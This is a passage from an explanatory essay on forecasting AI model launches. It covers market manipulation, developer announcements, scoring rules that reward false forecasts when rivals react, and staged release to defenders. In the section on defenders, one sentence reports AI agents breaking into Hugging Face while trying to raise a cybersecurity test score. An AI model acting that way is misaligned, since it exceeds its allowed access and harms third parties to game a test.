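Other traders may reverse the move. With Hanson's market maker, a trader who knows that the true chance is 30% can push the price from 60% back to 30% and expect to earn $1,838, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. To keep the price at 60%, the manipulator has to push it up again after each correction, and can expect to lose about $18,400 over ten pushes.

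In *A Manipulator Can Aid Market Accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that manipulation can even make prices more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target. Other traders know what target to expect on average, but not the exact one. These traders allow for the expected push, so it doesn't affect the price. The uncertain part still causes errors, which traders can profit from by learning more about the true value. This extra research may improve the price more than the manipulation harms it.

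This requires traders to suspect manipulation, to be right on average about its direction, and to have enough money to correct the price and a way to get better information. AI launches often fail the last condition because traders can't easily find out a secret launch date, however much they stand to gain, and the rules forbid the employees who know it from betting. A market with $4,100 of liquidity also offers little profit to traders who try to find out the date.

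*How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, suggests that markets can be slow to correct distorted prices. Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets and found that the effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to manipulate. Sixty days is almost twice the time between OpenAI's disclosure of GPT-6 Astra and the start of its roll-out, so a false price could last the whole time a rival is choosing its own date.

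### What developers gain from announcing early

Developers can influence forecasts more directly by announcing a date. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied announcements of new products in markets where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. After an announcement, some customers wait for the new product instead of buying the old one. The old product then gains fewer users, which makes the new one more attractive when it arrives. Even a truthful announcement can therefore decide which product wins. Customers as a whole may be worse off, because those who own the old product are left with a shrinking group of users.

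AI models have this property to some extent, since popular models attract more compatible software. Even without it, an announcement can work by persuading business customers to delay signing with a rival. App subscribers have less reason to wait because they can usually switch from month to month.

Vaporware is the software industry's name for announced products that arrive very late or never. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, modelled firms that announce products early to discourage rivals from developing competing ones. They also examined software industry data and concluded that some firms had used vaporware for this purpose.

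A missed date alone is poor evidence of such a bluff. OpenAI released the full-size o3 later than Altman had promised, but he may have believed his own forecast. Late tests can also reveal something a developer didn't know when it made its plans, as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

Announcing a false early release date helps developer B if it persuades a distant rival to cancel its model. But in the release-date formula, an earlier date for B makes A launch earlier, so the bluff would bring forward the competition that B wants to avoid. If A is a close rival, B would prefer A to expect B to launch late.

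### When a rival should believe an announcement

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it before acting. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey some information if the speaker's and listener's interests are similar enough.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to launch at any time from week 10 to week 30. B knows its launch date and wants A to plan for a date two weeks later. A can't trust an exact date from B, because B would add two weeks to the true one. If A responded by subtracting two weeks, B would add four.

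However, B can credibly say whether it will launch before or after week 16. A then plans for the middle of the range B indicates, which is week 13 if B says "before" and week 23 if B says "after". If B will launch in exactly week 16, it wants A to plan for week 18. Both of A's possible plans are five weeks away from that, so B has no reason to prefer either statement. B does better by saying "before" if it will launch earlier than week 16, and "after" if it will launch later.

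The more B wants to mislead A, the less it can credibly say. If B wants to shift A's plan by half a week, it can credibly tell A which of up to four date ranges applies. If it wants to shift the plan by five weeks or more, A should ignore the announcement and plan for week 20.

Public announcements may be more honest than private ones because they have more than one audience. Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed how this can happen in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). Suppose B wants A to expect a launch two weeks later than the true date, but wants customers to expect one two weeks earlier so that they wait. If B cares equally about both audiences, and its loss grows with the square of the gap between the date each expects and the date B wants it to expect, B does best to announce the true date. When B hints at a date to customers privately, it only has a reason to name an early one,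 so a rival that hears about the hint should suspect that the date is too early.

Rivals learn even less from a teaser without a date. The developer may want attention now, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, even if its own model isn't ready. Silence is also ambiguous. It would suggest a late launch if developers with early dates always announced them to please customers, but a developer may also keep quiet about an early launch so that rivals can't launch just before it.

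Readers of a leak also have to work out who wanted the story to appear. Axios, for example, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have models that may never be released. An employee who wanted stricter safeguards would have a reason to tell a journalist this, but so would one who wanted to impress investors. Polymarket then repeated the story on X, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026), so traders and rival developers may have reacted to the same leak.

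### What makes a false date costly

A rival should give more weight to an announcement that would hurt the developer if it proved false. OpenAI's plan to replace GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT on 23 December is more credible than a launch date alone, because OpenAI would have to keep the old model running or disappoint its users if the new one wasn't ready. A developer can also give outside customers early access, which lets them confirm that the model exists.

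An early announcement can reduce a developer's own sales as well as its rival's, because customers may put off buying its current model. This loss is smaller with monthly subscriptions, because subscribers can keep paying and get the new model when it arrives.

A false date also makes a developer's later announcements less credible. Suppose a bluff earns a developer $30 million, and being believed is worth $5 million at each later release. Six releases without credibility would cancel the gain. At 8 major releases a year, that would take nine months. The prospect of losing credibility deters bluffing less near the end of a race for lasting control, when the stakes are highest, because a developer that expects to win soon has little further use for its reputation. Announcements made at that stage therefore deserve less trust.

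Investors may also sue a company that sells shares to the public if it gives a date it knows to be false. Anthropic unveiled its filing for a share sale in October 2026, according to *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*, so it now has more reason to be careful about what it promises.

The penalties for missing an announced date can create a safety problem even when the announcement was honest. A developer that finds a dangerous fault a week before the promised date has to delay and disappoint customers or launch anyway. If customers and investors punish every missed date as if the announcement had been a bluff, the developer has more reason to launch. It could avoid some of this pressure by announcing a later date than it expects to need, but rivals who know it does this should then expect it to launch early.

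## How to score a release forecast that rivals can react to

A developer that announces a false date may lose its customers' trust. Outside forecasters have less to lose, so platforms and researchers usually judge them by a score. The usual scores reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the release. If rivals react to the forecast, a forecaster can sometimes score better by publishing a number they know is wrong.

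### Where the Brier score goes wrong

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − y)²

where p is the published probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the model comes out by the deadline and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they can expect a worse score from any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

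q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Here q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and (p − q)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. A forecaster who can't affect q can reduce only the penalty, which is zero when p = q.

Suppose that a forecast of developer B's release makes a rival hurry, which makes B hurry too. If publishing p makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.4p, the only forecast that stays correct once published is 1/3, with an expected score of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. If the forecaster publishes 0 instead, the true chance is 0.2 and the expected score is 0.200. The false forecast's error adds 0.04 to the expected score, but publishing it makes the release easier to predict, which lowers the part of the score due to uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.16.

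Replacing q with 0.2 + 0.4p simplifies the expected score to 0.2 + 0.2p², so reporting 0% gives the best expected score. If a rival believed that forecast, it would ignore a release with a one in five chance of happening.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for reporting 0% is infinite if the model then comes out, so nobody would report 0%. But given the same reaction, the forecaster would still score best by reporting about 18%, even though the true chance would then be 27%.

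Forecasters are unlikely to discover this trick by trial and error. The two Brier scores differ by only 0.022 on average, and luck affects each result much more than that. A forecaster would need about 2,900 releases with each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forecasters would instead have to work out the trick from how developers react, which few people know.

### How large the error can be

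Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. This is because the penalty for a false report is the square of its error, so a small error adds very little. In the example, lowering the forecast from 33.3% to 32.3% adds a penalty of less than 0.0001 but reduces the uncertainty by more than 0.001.

With the Brier score, this gain disappears only if the reaction function is flat at the correct forecast or the correct forecast is exactly 50%. If a smooth reaction function were drawn at random under the paper's fairly mild conditions, the probability of either would be zero. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of 0% and 100%, which can be both correct and best, as when two firms will each launch if they expect the other to.

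The size of the error depends on s, the slope of the reaction function. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier score to zero gives

p − q = s(p − 0.5)

The best report is therefore wrong by the slope times its distance from 50%. If the best report is 0% or 100%, the error can be smaller than this but not larger. It follows that the error is never more than half the largest slope. The table shows what happens if the correct forecast is 1/3 and the reaction function is a straight line:

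| Slope | Report with the best expected score | True chance after that report | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 37% | 32% | 5 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 33% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 32% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 7% | 7 |

The error is smaller in the last row because the true chance follows the report closely. The report is still far from 33%, the only figure that would have been correct.

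Nobody knows how much a change in a published release forecast shifts the true chance of release. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points shifts that chance by less than one point, the forecast with the best expected score is off by at most five points, and the Brier score is probably good enough. The risk of rewarding an inaccurate forecast is greatest for a single trusted, influential forecaster and least for the small traders in Oesterheld and colleagues' market model.

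For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. One such rule pays the forecaster

e^(kp) × (1/k + 1 − p) if the event happens

e^(kp) × (1/k − p) if it doesn't

where a higher payment is better. The best report is then wrong by s/k. With a slope of 0.4 and k = 40, the forecaster in the example would do best to report 35%, when the true chance would be 34%.

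The drawback is that the payment is far more sensitive to errors at high probabilities than at low ones. With k = 40, a small error costs the forecaster almost 800 times as much when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule ensuring small errors has this problem to some degree. They doubt that anyone would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another.

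The new rule also gives forecasters a reason to prefer one correct forecast over another. In the earlier bank-run example, it gives the best score to a forecast near 90%, the highest of the three correct ones. A forecaster could therefore get a better score by causing a bank run and predicting it accurately.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired for every reaction of a given strength. For weak reactions, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the reaction's slope. A forecast of whether a release will come "this quarter, next quarter or later" already has three outcomes. Asking one forecaster a separate yes-or-no question about each deadline doesn't help, because the total of the scores is a proper rule for the whole set of dates and the same theorem applies.

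Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random reaction functions with five possible outcomes. On average, the best report was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, which is like moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The errors were usually well below the theoretical limit calculated from the strength of the reaction alone. Because the reactions in these simulations were invented, we can't use them to estimate how large the errors are for AI launches.

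### Forecasting B's date given A's date

A conditional forecast could give developer B a 70% chance of launching by June if its rival, developer A, launches in March. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct figure is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast cannot affect B except through A's date, and no hidden cause affects both developers' dates.

A chip shortage is one possible common cause. Suppose a shortage is 50% likely, and B has a 30% chance of launching by June if there is one and a 90% chance if there isn't. A would normally launch in March only if there were no shortage, so B's chance after a March launch by A is 90%. But if the published forecast persuades A to launch in March whether or not there is a shortage, A's launch is no longer evidence about the chip supply. B's chance is then 60%, so the conditional forecast of 90% is wrong. The forecaster could solve this by giving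 separate figures for B's chance with and without a shortage, if outsiders can tell whether there is one.

The problem is harder when B reads the forecast itself. Suppose A launches in March and B, hoping to surprise the market, waits if the published chance of B launching by June is above 50% and launches otherwise. As with the officials who delayed a release in the earlier example, no figure is then correct, even though the forecast is conditional on A's date. If B's reaction varies smoothly with the published figure, a correct figure exists, but the forecaster may again score better by publishing a false one.

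B's staff have an interest in forecasts of their own launch, so this problem is probably common. A forecaster could also condition the forecast on B's plans, but a forecast that B will launch in June is hardly useful if it assumes B has already decided to do so.

Even when conditioning works, ordinary scores can reward false forecasts. Suppose A wants a month without competition from B. The chance of this is 50% if A launches in March and 25% if it launches in May, and A chooses the month with the higher published chance. If the forecaster publishes the true chances, A launches in March and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives March 20%, A launches in May and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false figure is never scored, because A doesn't launch in March. Boeken and colleagues use the same probabilities in an example adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas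 Sandholm.

One of Boeken and colleagues' two remedies gives the forecaster A's payoff plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference A's choice of month makes to its expected payoff, so that the forecaster can't gain by steering A to the wrong month. Suppose releasing in a month without competition is worth 1 to A and any other outcome is worth 0. A's expected payoff is then 0.25 higher in March than in May. If the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), an honest forecaster expects 0.65, while one who steers A to May expects only 0.41.

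This could work for a consultant whom A hires. It is less suitable for a public forecast, because rivals have different interests and the forecaster can't share them all. It also fails if B reads the forecast and reacts.

The other remedy is to remove the uncertainty from the score and charge only for the error. For the Brier score, this leaves (p − q)². In the example at the start, the correct forecast of 1/3 would then cost nothing, while a forecast of 0% would cost 0.04. Nobody knows q, but it is possible to estimate the error from repeated outcomes. If the event happens in a share h of n cases with the same forecast, the estimate is

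(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten similar releases a 1/3 chance of happening on time, and three do. The estimated squared error is −0.022. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many sets of cases equals the true squared error. The method works even if B reads the forecast, provided a correct forecast exists.

However, for every condition that occurs, the formula needs at least two outcomes produced by the same forecast and the same reaction. GPT-6 Astra came out only once. A platform could group several launches, but the developers' plans and reactions would probably differ too much from one launch to the next.

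### Launch dates that nobody chooses

Traders in a market can also profit from false conditional forecasts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers a market considers more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives Ann 60% and Bob 80% (names added), but one trader knows that Ann's true chance is 70%. If the trader only raises Ann's price to 70%, the manager still hires Bob and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes Bob's price below 70%, the manager hires Ann and the correction pays off.

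According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can make honest forecasts strictly best if the decision maker always picks the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues extend the result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. Honest forecasts are therefore strictly best only if the decision maker might choose any of the options, however bad it looks.

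The solution is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose A picks the month that looks better 90% of the time and the other month 10% of the time. If the forecasts favour March, a score for March is divided by 0.9 and a score for May by 0.1. An honest forecaster then expects a total of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whichever month the forecasts favour. Falsely giving March 20% adds 0.09 to the expected total, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying.

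Rare choices make the scores very large. If A chose the worse month only 1% of the time, the score for that month would be multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues show that the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as this chance approaches zero. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version with the same expected payoff in which people trade contracts instead of submitting probabilities.

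A prediction platform can randomly choose when to publish its own forecasts. It can't randomize an AI developer's launch dates, and no developer is likely to choose a major launch date by lottery just to encourage honest forecasting.

### Sealed and delayed forecasts

A sealed forecast stays secret until the deadline has passed. The forecaster can publish a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the forecast, to prove later that they didn't change it. Rivals can't react to a forecast they haven't seen, so the Brier score is proper again. The disadvantage is that nobody can use the forecast before the deadline.

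A sealed forecast can also help check a public one. After one forecaster publishes a figure, another could seal an estimate of the true chance given that publication. In the example with the 0% forecast, the sealed estimate should be 20%, and opening it later would reveal the error. The two forecasters must be different people. Someone who made both forecasts would have even more reason to publish 0%, because doing so would also make the sealed estimate easier to get right.

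As a compromise, a platform could publish nine out of ten forecasts, chosen at random, and score only the one it kept secret. The forecaster then has no reason to influence the release, because only forecasts that had no influence are scored. Suppose the true chance of release is 30% without a published forecast. An honest forecaster reports 30%, and publishing that raises the chance to 32%. The forecast is then two points off, whereas the forecast with the best ordinary Brier score is 20 points off.

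The same lottery would test whether forecasts affect launches, because chance alone would decide which forecasts rivals saw. Suppose 30% of releases happen on time without a published forecast and 40% with one. Detecting this difference would take about 350 releases in each group, or almost 18 years if five developers each had 8 major releases a year. If publication raised the figure to 60%, the test would need only about 40 in each group, which would take two years.

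Platforms could instead delay every forecast by a random number of weeks. If developers react to the forecasts, their plans should tend to change after publication rather than before. This test gets more data from each launch, but the researcher needs to know the developers' plans from week to week. It also works only if the forecasts don't leak and aren't already obvious from other sources.

Short-range forecasts leave less time for reactions. Boeken and colleagues mention that some researchers forecast Covid-19 cases only a short time ahead, too soon for new public health measures to have much effect. But a developer can halt a release within hours, so a short horizon offers less protection against reactions when the forecast concerns a pause.

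Whatever the horizon, platforms should keep a dated record of every revision. Suppose a forecast of week 20 leads developers to plan for week 18.4, and the forecaster then keeps revising the forecast to match their plans until they launch. The last revision may look excellent, even though the original forecast helped cause the change. A score averaged over the whole period would include the early error, and readers could use the record to check whether the forecast or the plan changed first.

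Forecasters who can revise have another reason to mislead. Chen and colleagues note that a trader may give a false forecast early, let others copy the mistake, and profit by correcting it later. Scoring each revision with a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because the trader will accept a worse score on one revision to gain more on the next.

Costa recommends that anyone who publishes a dated AI forecast also commit in advance to a test of it, either a proper score or the share of outcomes that fall within the predicted range. This stops forecasters from choosing whichever test makes them look best.

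### Scoring dates

For a full distribution of dates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance of release by time t, and H(t) is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. A lower score is again better. If time is in weeks, so is the score, and a forecast of a single date scores the number of weeks it was off by. Suppose a forecaster thinks weeks 10 and 14 are equally likely, and the release comes in week 12. F is 0.5 from week 10 to week 14, so the squared difference between F and H is 0.25 for those four weeks, and the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1 week.

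In mid-August, for example, Polymarket priced the release of GPT-6 Astra at four deadlines, from 13% for the end of August to 89% for the end of October. The average Brier score across the four is 0.11 if the release came in the first half of September, and 0.20 if it came only on 7 October, when OpenAI listed GPT-6 "for everyone". The same forecast's score therefore almost doubles depending on what counts as a release.

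The CRPS has the same weakness as the Brier score when forecasts affect outcomes, because forecasters may improve their score by making the release date more predictable. Boeken and colleagues' second remedy also works for dates, using the energy score, which is the same as the CRPS for a single date. But the remedy needs repeated outcomes and a forecast with a finite average date, and the average is infinite if there is any chance that the model will never come out.

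Platforms can avoid this problem by counting only deadlines up to a fixed limit, such as a year after the forecast. They can also calculate part of the score before the limit. If a model isn't out by week 10 and the forecaster gave it a 20% chance of release for every deadline between weeks 8 and 10, the score for those two weeks is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

Scoring only the questions that have already resolved is a mistake. Suppose 100 models each have a 50% chance of release by December, and 25 are out by June. Every question resolved so far is a "yes", so a forecaster who gave every model 100% has a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who correctly gave 50% scores 0.25. If 50 models are out by December, the first forecaster's average rises to 0.5 and the second's stays at 0.25.

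### Scoring shelved models: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but then announced that it was holding the model back. A platform with a question about the release date could have responded to the announcement in several ways.

Cancelling the question would be the worst option, because it removes the cases in which a developer decides to pause. Suppose developers shelve three of ten planned models. If all ten count, a forecaster who correctly gives each model a 70% chance of release has an average Brier score of 0.21, and an overconfident forecaster who gives each 95% has a worse score of 0.27. If the platform drops the three shelved models, the overconfident forecaster's score improves to 0.0025, while the accurate forecaster's improves only to 0.09.

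The platform shouldn't resolve the question to "no" on the day of the announcement either, unless the question was about the announcement itself. Shelving a model makes its release less likely, but OpenAI could still change its mind before the deadline.

For a question about dates, the choice of limit strongly affects the score. Suppose one forecaster gave GPT-6.1 Astra an 80% chance of release two weeks into October and otherwise expected no release within a year. If the model doesn't come out in the 52 weeks from 1 October, this forecaster's CRPS is 50 × 0.64 = 32 weeks with a 52-week limit and about 15 weeks with a 26-week limit. A forecaster who gave the same date a 50% chance would score 12.5 weeks and 6 weeks. The forecasters rank in the same order under both limits, but the longer limit gives cancellation much more weight relative to an error of a week or two.

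It might be fairer to score separately whether the model comes out and when. The date score would then cover only the models that developers release. This could bring back the problem of the unchosen month, since a forecaster whose date was probably wrong would gain if the forecast helped persuade the developer to cancel. Few release forecasts are likely to have that much influence.

The rules should also specify in advance whether a successor counts as the original model. If OpenAI adds safeguards to GPT-6.1 Astra and releases it under another name, forecasters could argue over whether the original came out. Polymarket's late decision to count any "Mythos-class" model caused a similar dispute.

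Pauses are even harder to score because they may be secret. If a developer halts a training run without telling anyone, a forecaster who correctly predicted a pause will appear to be wrong. Asking whether the developer will announce a pause by a certain date is easier to settle, but it tests forecasts of the announcement rather than the pause itself.

### How accurate forecasts have been

Forecasters on Metaculus predicted a date for GPT-6's release that was about six months too late, and those on Polymarket predicted one that was slightly late. These forecasts are too few to measure accuracy. Manifold's traders correctly thought a release before June was unlikely, but almost anyone could have said so by May. A forecast based on OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 Astra would have given too early a date.

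The evidence about forecasts of scientific advances is better. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six AI models on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in fields including biology, medicine and AI. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.4, is older than the leading models of autumn 2026.

The AI models were close to chance at predicting whether a described advance would happen. The best was right 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also predicted dates that were too late. The median error was about six and a half months for GPT-5.4 and over two years for the much older GPT-4o. Only 15% of GPT-5.4's dates were within three months of the correct one.

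Part of this lateness may come from how the researchers chose the events, since the date questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to come in any month of 2026 or 2027. The middle of that period is a sensible forecast, but it will seem more than ten months late on average if researchers count only advances that came by March 2026.

Wu and colleagues also found that always naming the average date of the test events would have beaten every AI model. That is a harsh comparison, because a forecaster can't know the average date in advance. A fairer test is a question they asked before the outcome was known. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%, and they asked the AI models when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted, but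 one early result could easily be luck.

Given the same background information on 100 advances in AI, people were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. Their dates were also closer, with scores equivalent to constant errors of about four months for people and six for GPT-4o (0.65 and 0.54 on a scale that falls from 1 as the error grows). Many of the advances had already happened when the people answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered an advance without realising it.

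It is unclear how far these results apply to product launches. A developer can choose when to release a finished model, and leaks or announcements often reveal its plans, whereas a scientific advance doesn't usually have a planned date. Release forecasts made a few weeks ahead should therefore be more accurate than forecasts of scientific advances, though a developer can also change a launch date for reasons unrelated to its progress.

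Forecasters who try to predict launches from technical progress have little data to test their methods on. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a measurement of how long a task they could complete. None of the closed systems from 2026 had a compute estimate. Seven systems are enough to fit a line, but they give little idea of how well that line would predict the next launch.

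## How to publish and use release forecasts

Even an accurate release forecast can lead a developer to cut its testing short. A publisher therefore has to decide who should see the forecast, when, and in what form.

### Who should see a forecast

| Option | Who gains | Who stays uninformed | How rivals could react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Everyone who plans around launches | Nobody | Change launches or tests immediately |
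| Publish after a delay | Researchers, and readers whose plans can wait | Anyone who has to act during the delay | Only in ways that are still possible by then |
| Tell only officials and evaluators | Governments and testers | Customers, small developers and most defenders | Through leaks, or by watching what officials do |
| Give a range instead of a date | Readers who need to know how uncertain the date is | Readers who need a single date | Prepare for the early end of the range |
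| Give a conditional forecast | Whoever controls the condition | Readers who can't tell whether the condition will hold | Try to bring the condition about |

Delaying a forecast's publication can prevent a rival's safer reactions while leaving time for riskier ones. Suppose a forecaster learns ten weeks ahead that developer B will launch a model, but waits six weeks to publish. Developer A might have used ten weeks' notice to add staff and finish its own model sooner, but with four weeks it may only have time to shorten its safety tests. Sealing the forecast until after the launch prevents any reaction and makes scoring fairer, but nobody can use the forecast to plan.

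*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games in which people acted out an AI race, offers some support for sharing forecasts only with officials.

It argues for compulsory transparency "even if just for government officials". In the same games, players often stole trained models or algorithmic secrets without the victim noticing. A confidential forecast is much easier to steal than a model, and a rival that stole one would know something its competitors didn't. Officials can also reveal the date by booking testers for a particular week.

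When a forecaster is unsure, giving a range is more honest than giving a single date, but it can make developers hurry. In the earlier example with k = 1, if A minds only being late, a forecast of exactly week 22 leaves its launch in week 20. Wider ranges move A's best date earlier, even when the average forecast is still week 22. Even odds of week 20 and week 24 move it to week 19.3, and even odds of week 14 and week 30 move it to week 17.3. The publisher can reduce this effect by explaining the range. If the early date depends on B passing a test, for example, A can wait for news of the test before changing its plans.

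Conditional forecasts help officials decide whether to ask for more tests. But if a forecast gives developer B an 80% chance of launching by June without the extra tests and a 20% chance with them, B's rival, developer A, can also see how much it could gain by lobbying for the tests.

Publishing research findings would affect the race differently from publishing release dates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress. In an illustrative calibration, the takeoff lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on research. In the model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. A release forecast leaves the leader's findings secret, so the others still have a prize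 to race for. Every developer would have to publish its findings, because Gan also finds that restraint by one developer doesn't slow the race.

### Whether to shade forecasts later

In the earlier example of a reaction function with a slope of one half, the correct published forecast is week 18. Forecasting week 14 makes both developers launch in week 16, two weeks sooner than they otherwise would, while forecasting week 22 makes them launch in week 20, when they are fully prepared. A publisher who cares about safety might therefore add a few weeks to the forecast whenever the date is uncertain.

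The developers themselves might welcome the false forecast, because it would help both of them do what they would have preferred anyway. Under the release-date formula, each loses 8 if they launch together in week 18, but only 4 if they launch together in week 20.

However, adding weeks to the forecast works only while the developers believe the forecast. If they give it a weight of one quarter, the slope is one eighth, and adding four weeks delays the launches by only half a week. If A realises that the publisher has added four weeks but B doesn't, A can expect B to launch in week 20, so A does best by launching in week 19. B's cost is then 9, compared with 8 under an honest forecast.

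Readers who know that a publisher adds weeks to its forecasts will also subtract those weeks. In the earlier cheap-talk example, readers know the publisher wants them to plan for a date four weeks later than the true one, so it can credibly say only whether B will launch before or after week 12.

Evaluators and defenders would suffer too, since they would prepare for a launch in week 22 and face it in week 20. A publisher who thinks a forecast would do harm should openly withhold or delay it instead. Readers would know less, but they wouldn't plan around a date that the publisher knew was wrong.

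### Planning with an honest forecast

A developer can protect its safety tests by setting its earliest acceptable launch date before it reads any forecast. Suppose developer A, which will be fully ready in week 20, decides not to launch before week 18. Without this rule, A would respond to a forecast that rival B will launch in week 12 by launching in week 15. The rule raises A's loss from 50 to 68 if B launches in week 12, but lowers it from 26 to 8 if B launches in week 18. If these are the only two possibilities, the rule reduces A's expected loss whenever the forecast is less than 50% likely to be right.

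A should also write down its planned date before reading the forecast and record any later change. It could then measure how much forecasts affect its own decisions, which outsiders can't do.

Evaluators should usually choose when to be ready by weighing the harm of being late against the harm of waiting, rather than by planning for the most likely release date. Suppose being ready a week late is four times as bad for an evaluator as having its staff wait a week. It should then be ready by the date when the chance of release reaches 20%, since 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. For GPT-6 Astra, Polymarket's mid-August prices implied a date of about 4 September, if the chance rose steadily between the listed deadlines. OpenAI began the roll-out on 3 September. An evaluator that planned for the date with a 50% chance, about 19 September, would have been more than two weeks late.

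Testing before release has to start even earlier. An evaluator who needed three weeks for the tests would have had to begin around 14 August, about when traders set those prices. Market forecasts therefore can't replace notice from the developer.

Governments can ask for that notice. *The "Safety" Cartel* (aicentral) reports that the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If the law also required developers to report planned launch dates, officials could check those dates against public forecasts. A developer that reports a December launch when prices in a busy prediction market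 point to October should have to explain the difference.

Officials shouldn't let a market price trigger a delay automatically, because rivals could exploit the rule. If the trigger were 50% and the true probability were 45%, a competitor could delay another developer's launch by pushing the price to 51%. With the automated market maker described earlier and a liquidity parameter of $10,000, the expected cost would be only $72.

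### Giving defenders a head start

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said that companies might have to pace AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies can give defenders more time by letting them use a new model before attackers can.

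*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. A developer can release its model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to the public a fixed number of weeks later. A defender and an attacker then race over each fault in a piece of software. The defender must find the fault, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker must find the fault and write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit.

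Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. Once an exploit is ready, each week of attacks does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of users without the patch. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix known faults, so Landolt and colleagues assume a patch reaches another 11% of users each week.

Nobody has directly measured the chances of writing an exploit or a patch. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of turning a known fault into an exploit rose from 14% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%.

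Adding up the average time for each step shows why the order of access matters. These figures are for a single fault and leave out exploits based on the patch:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving both sides the new model speeds up both but helps the attacker more. On average, the patch ships first only when the defender alone has the model.

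In the full model, with two faults and a period of 48 weeks, the developer does best by giving defenders the AI model 24 weeks before the public. Compared with immediate public release, attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.27, and the defender's losses fall by 3.48 from a total of 13.22. Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer loses 0.05 for each week of waiting, or 1.2 in total, leaving a net gain of 2.28.

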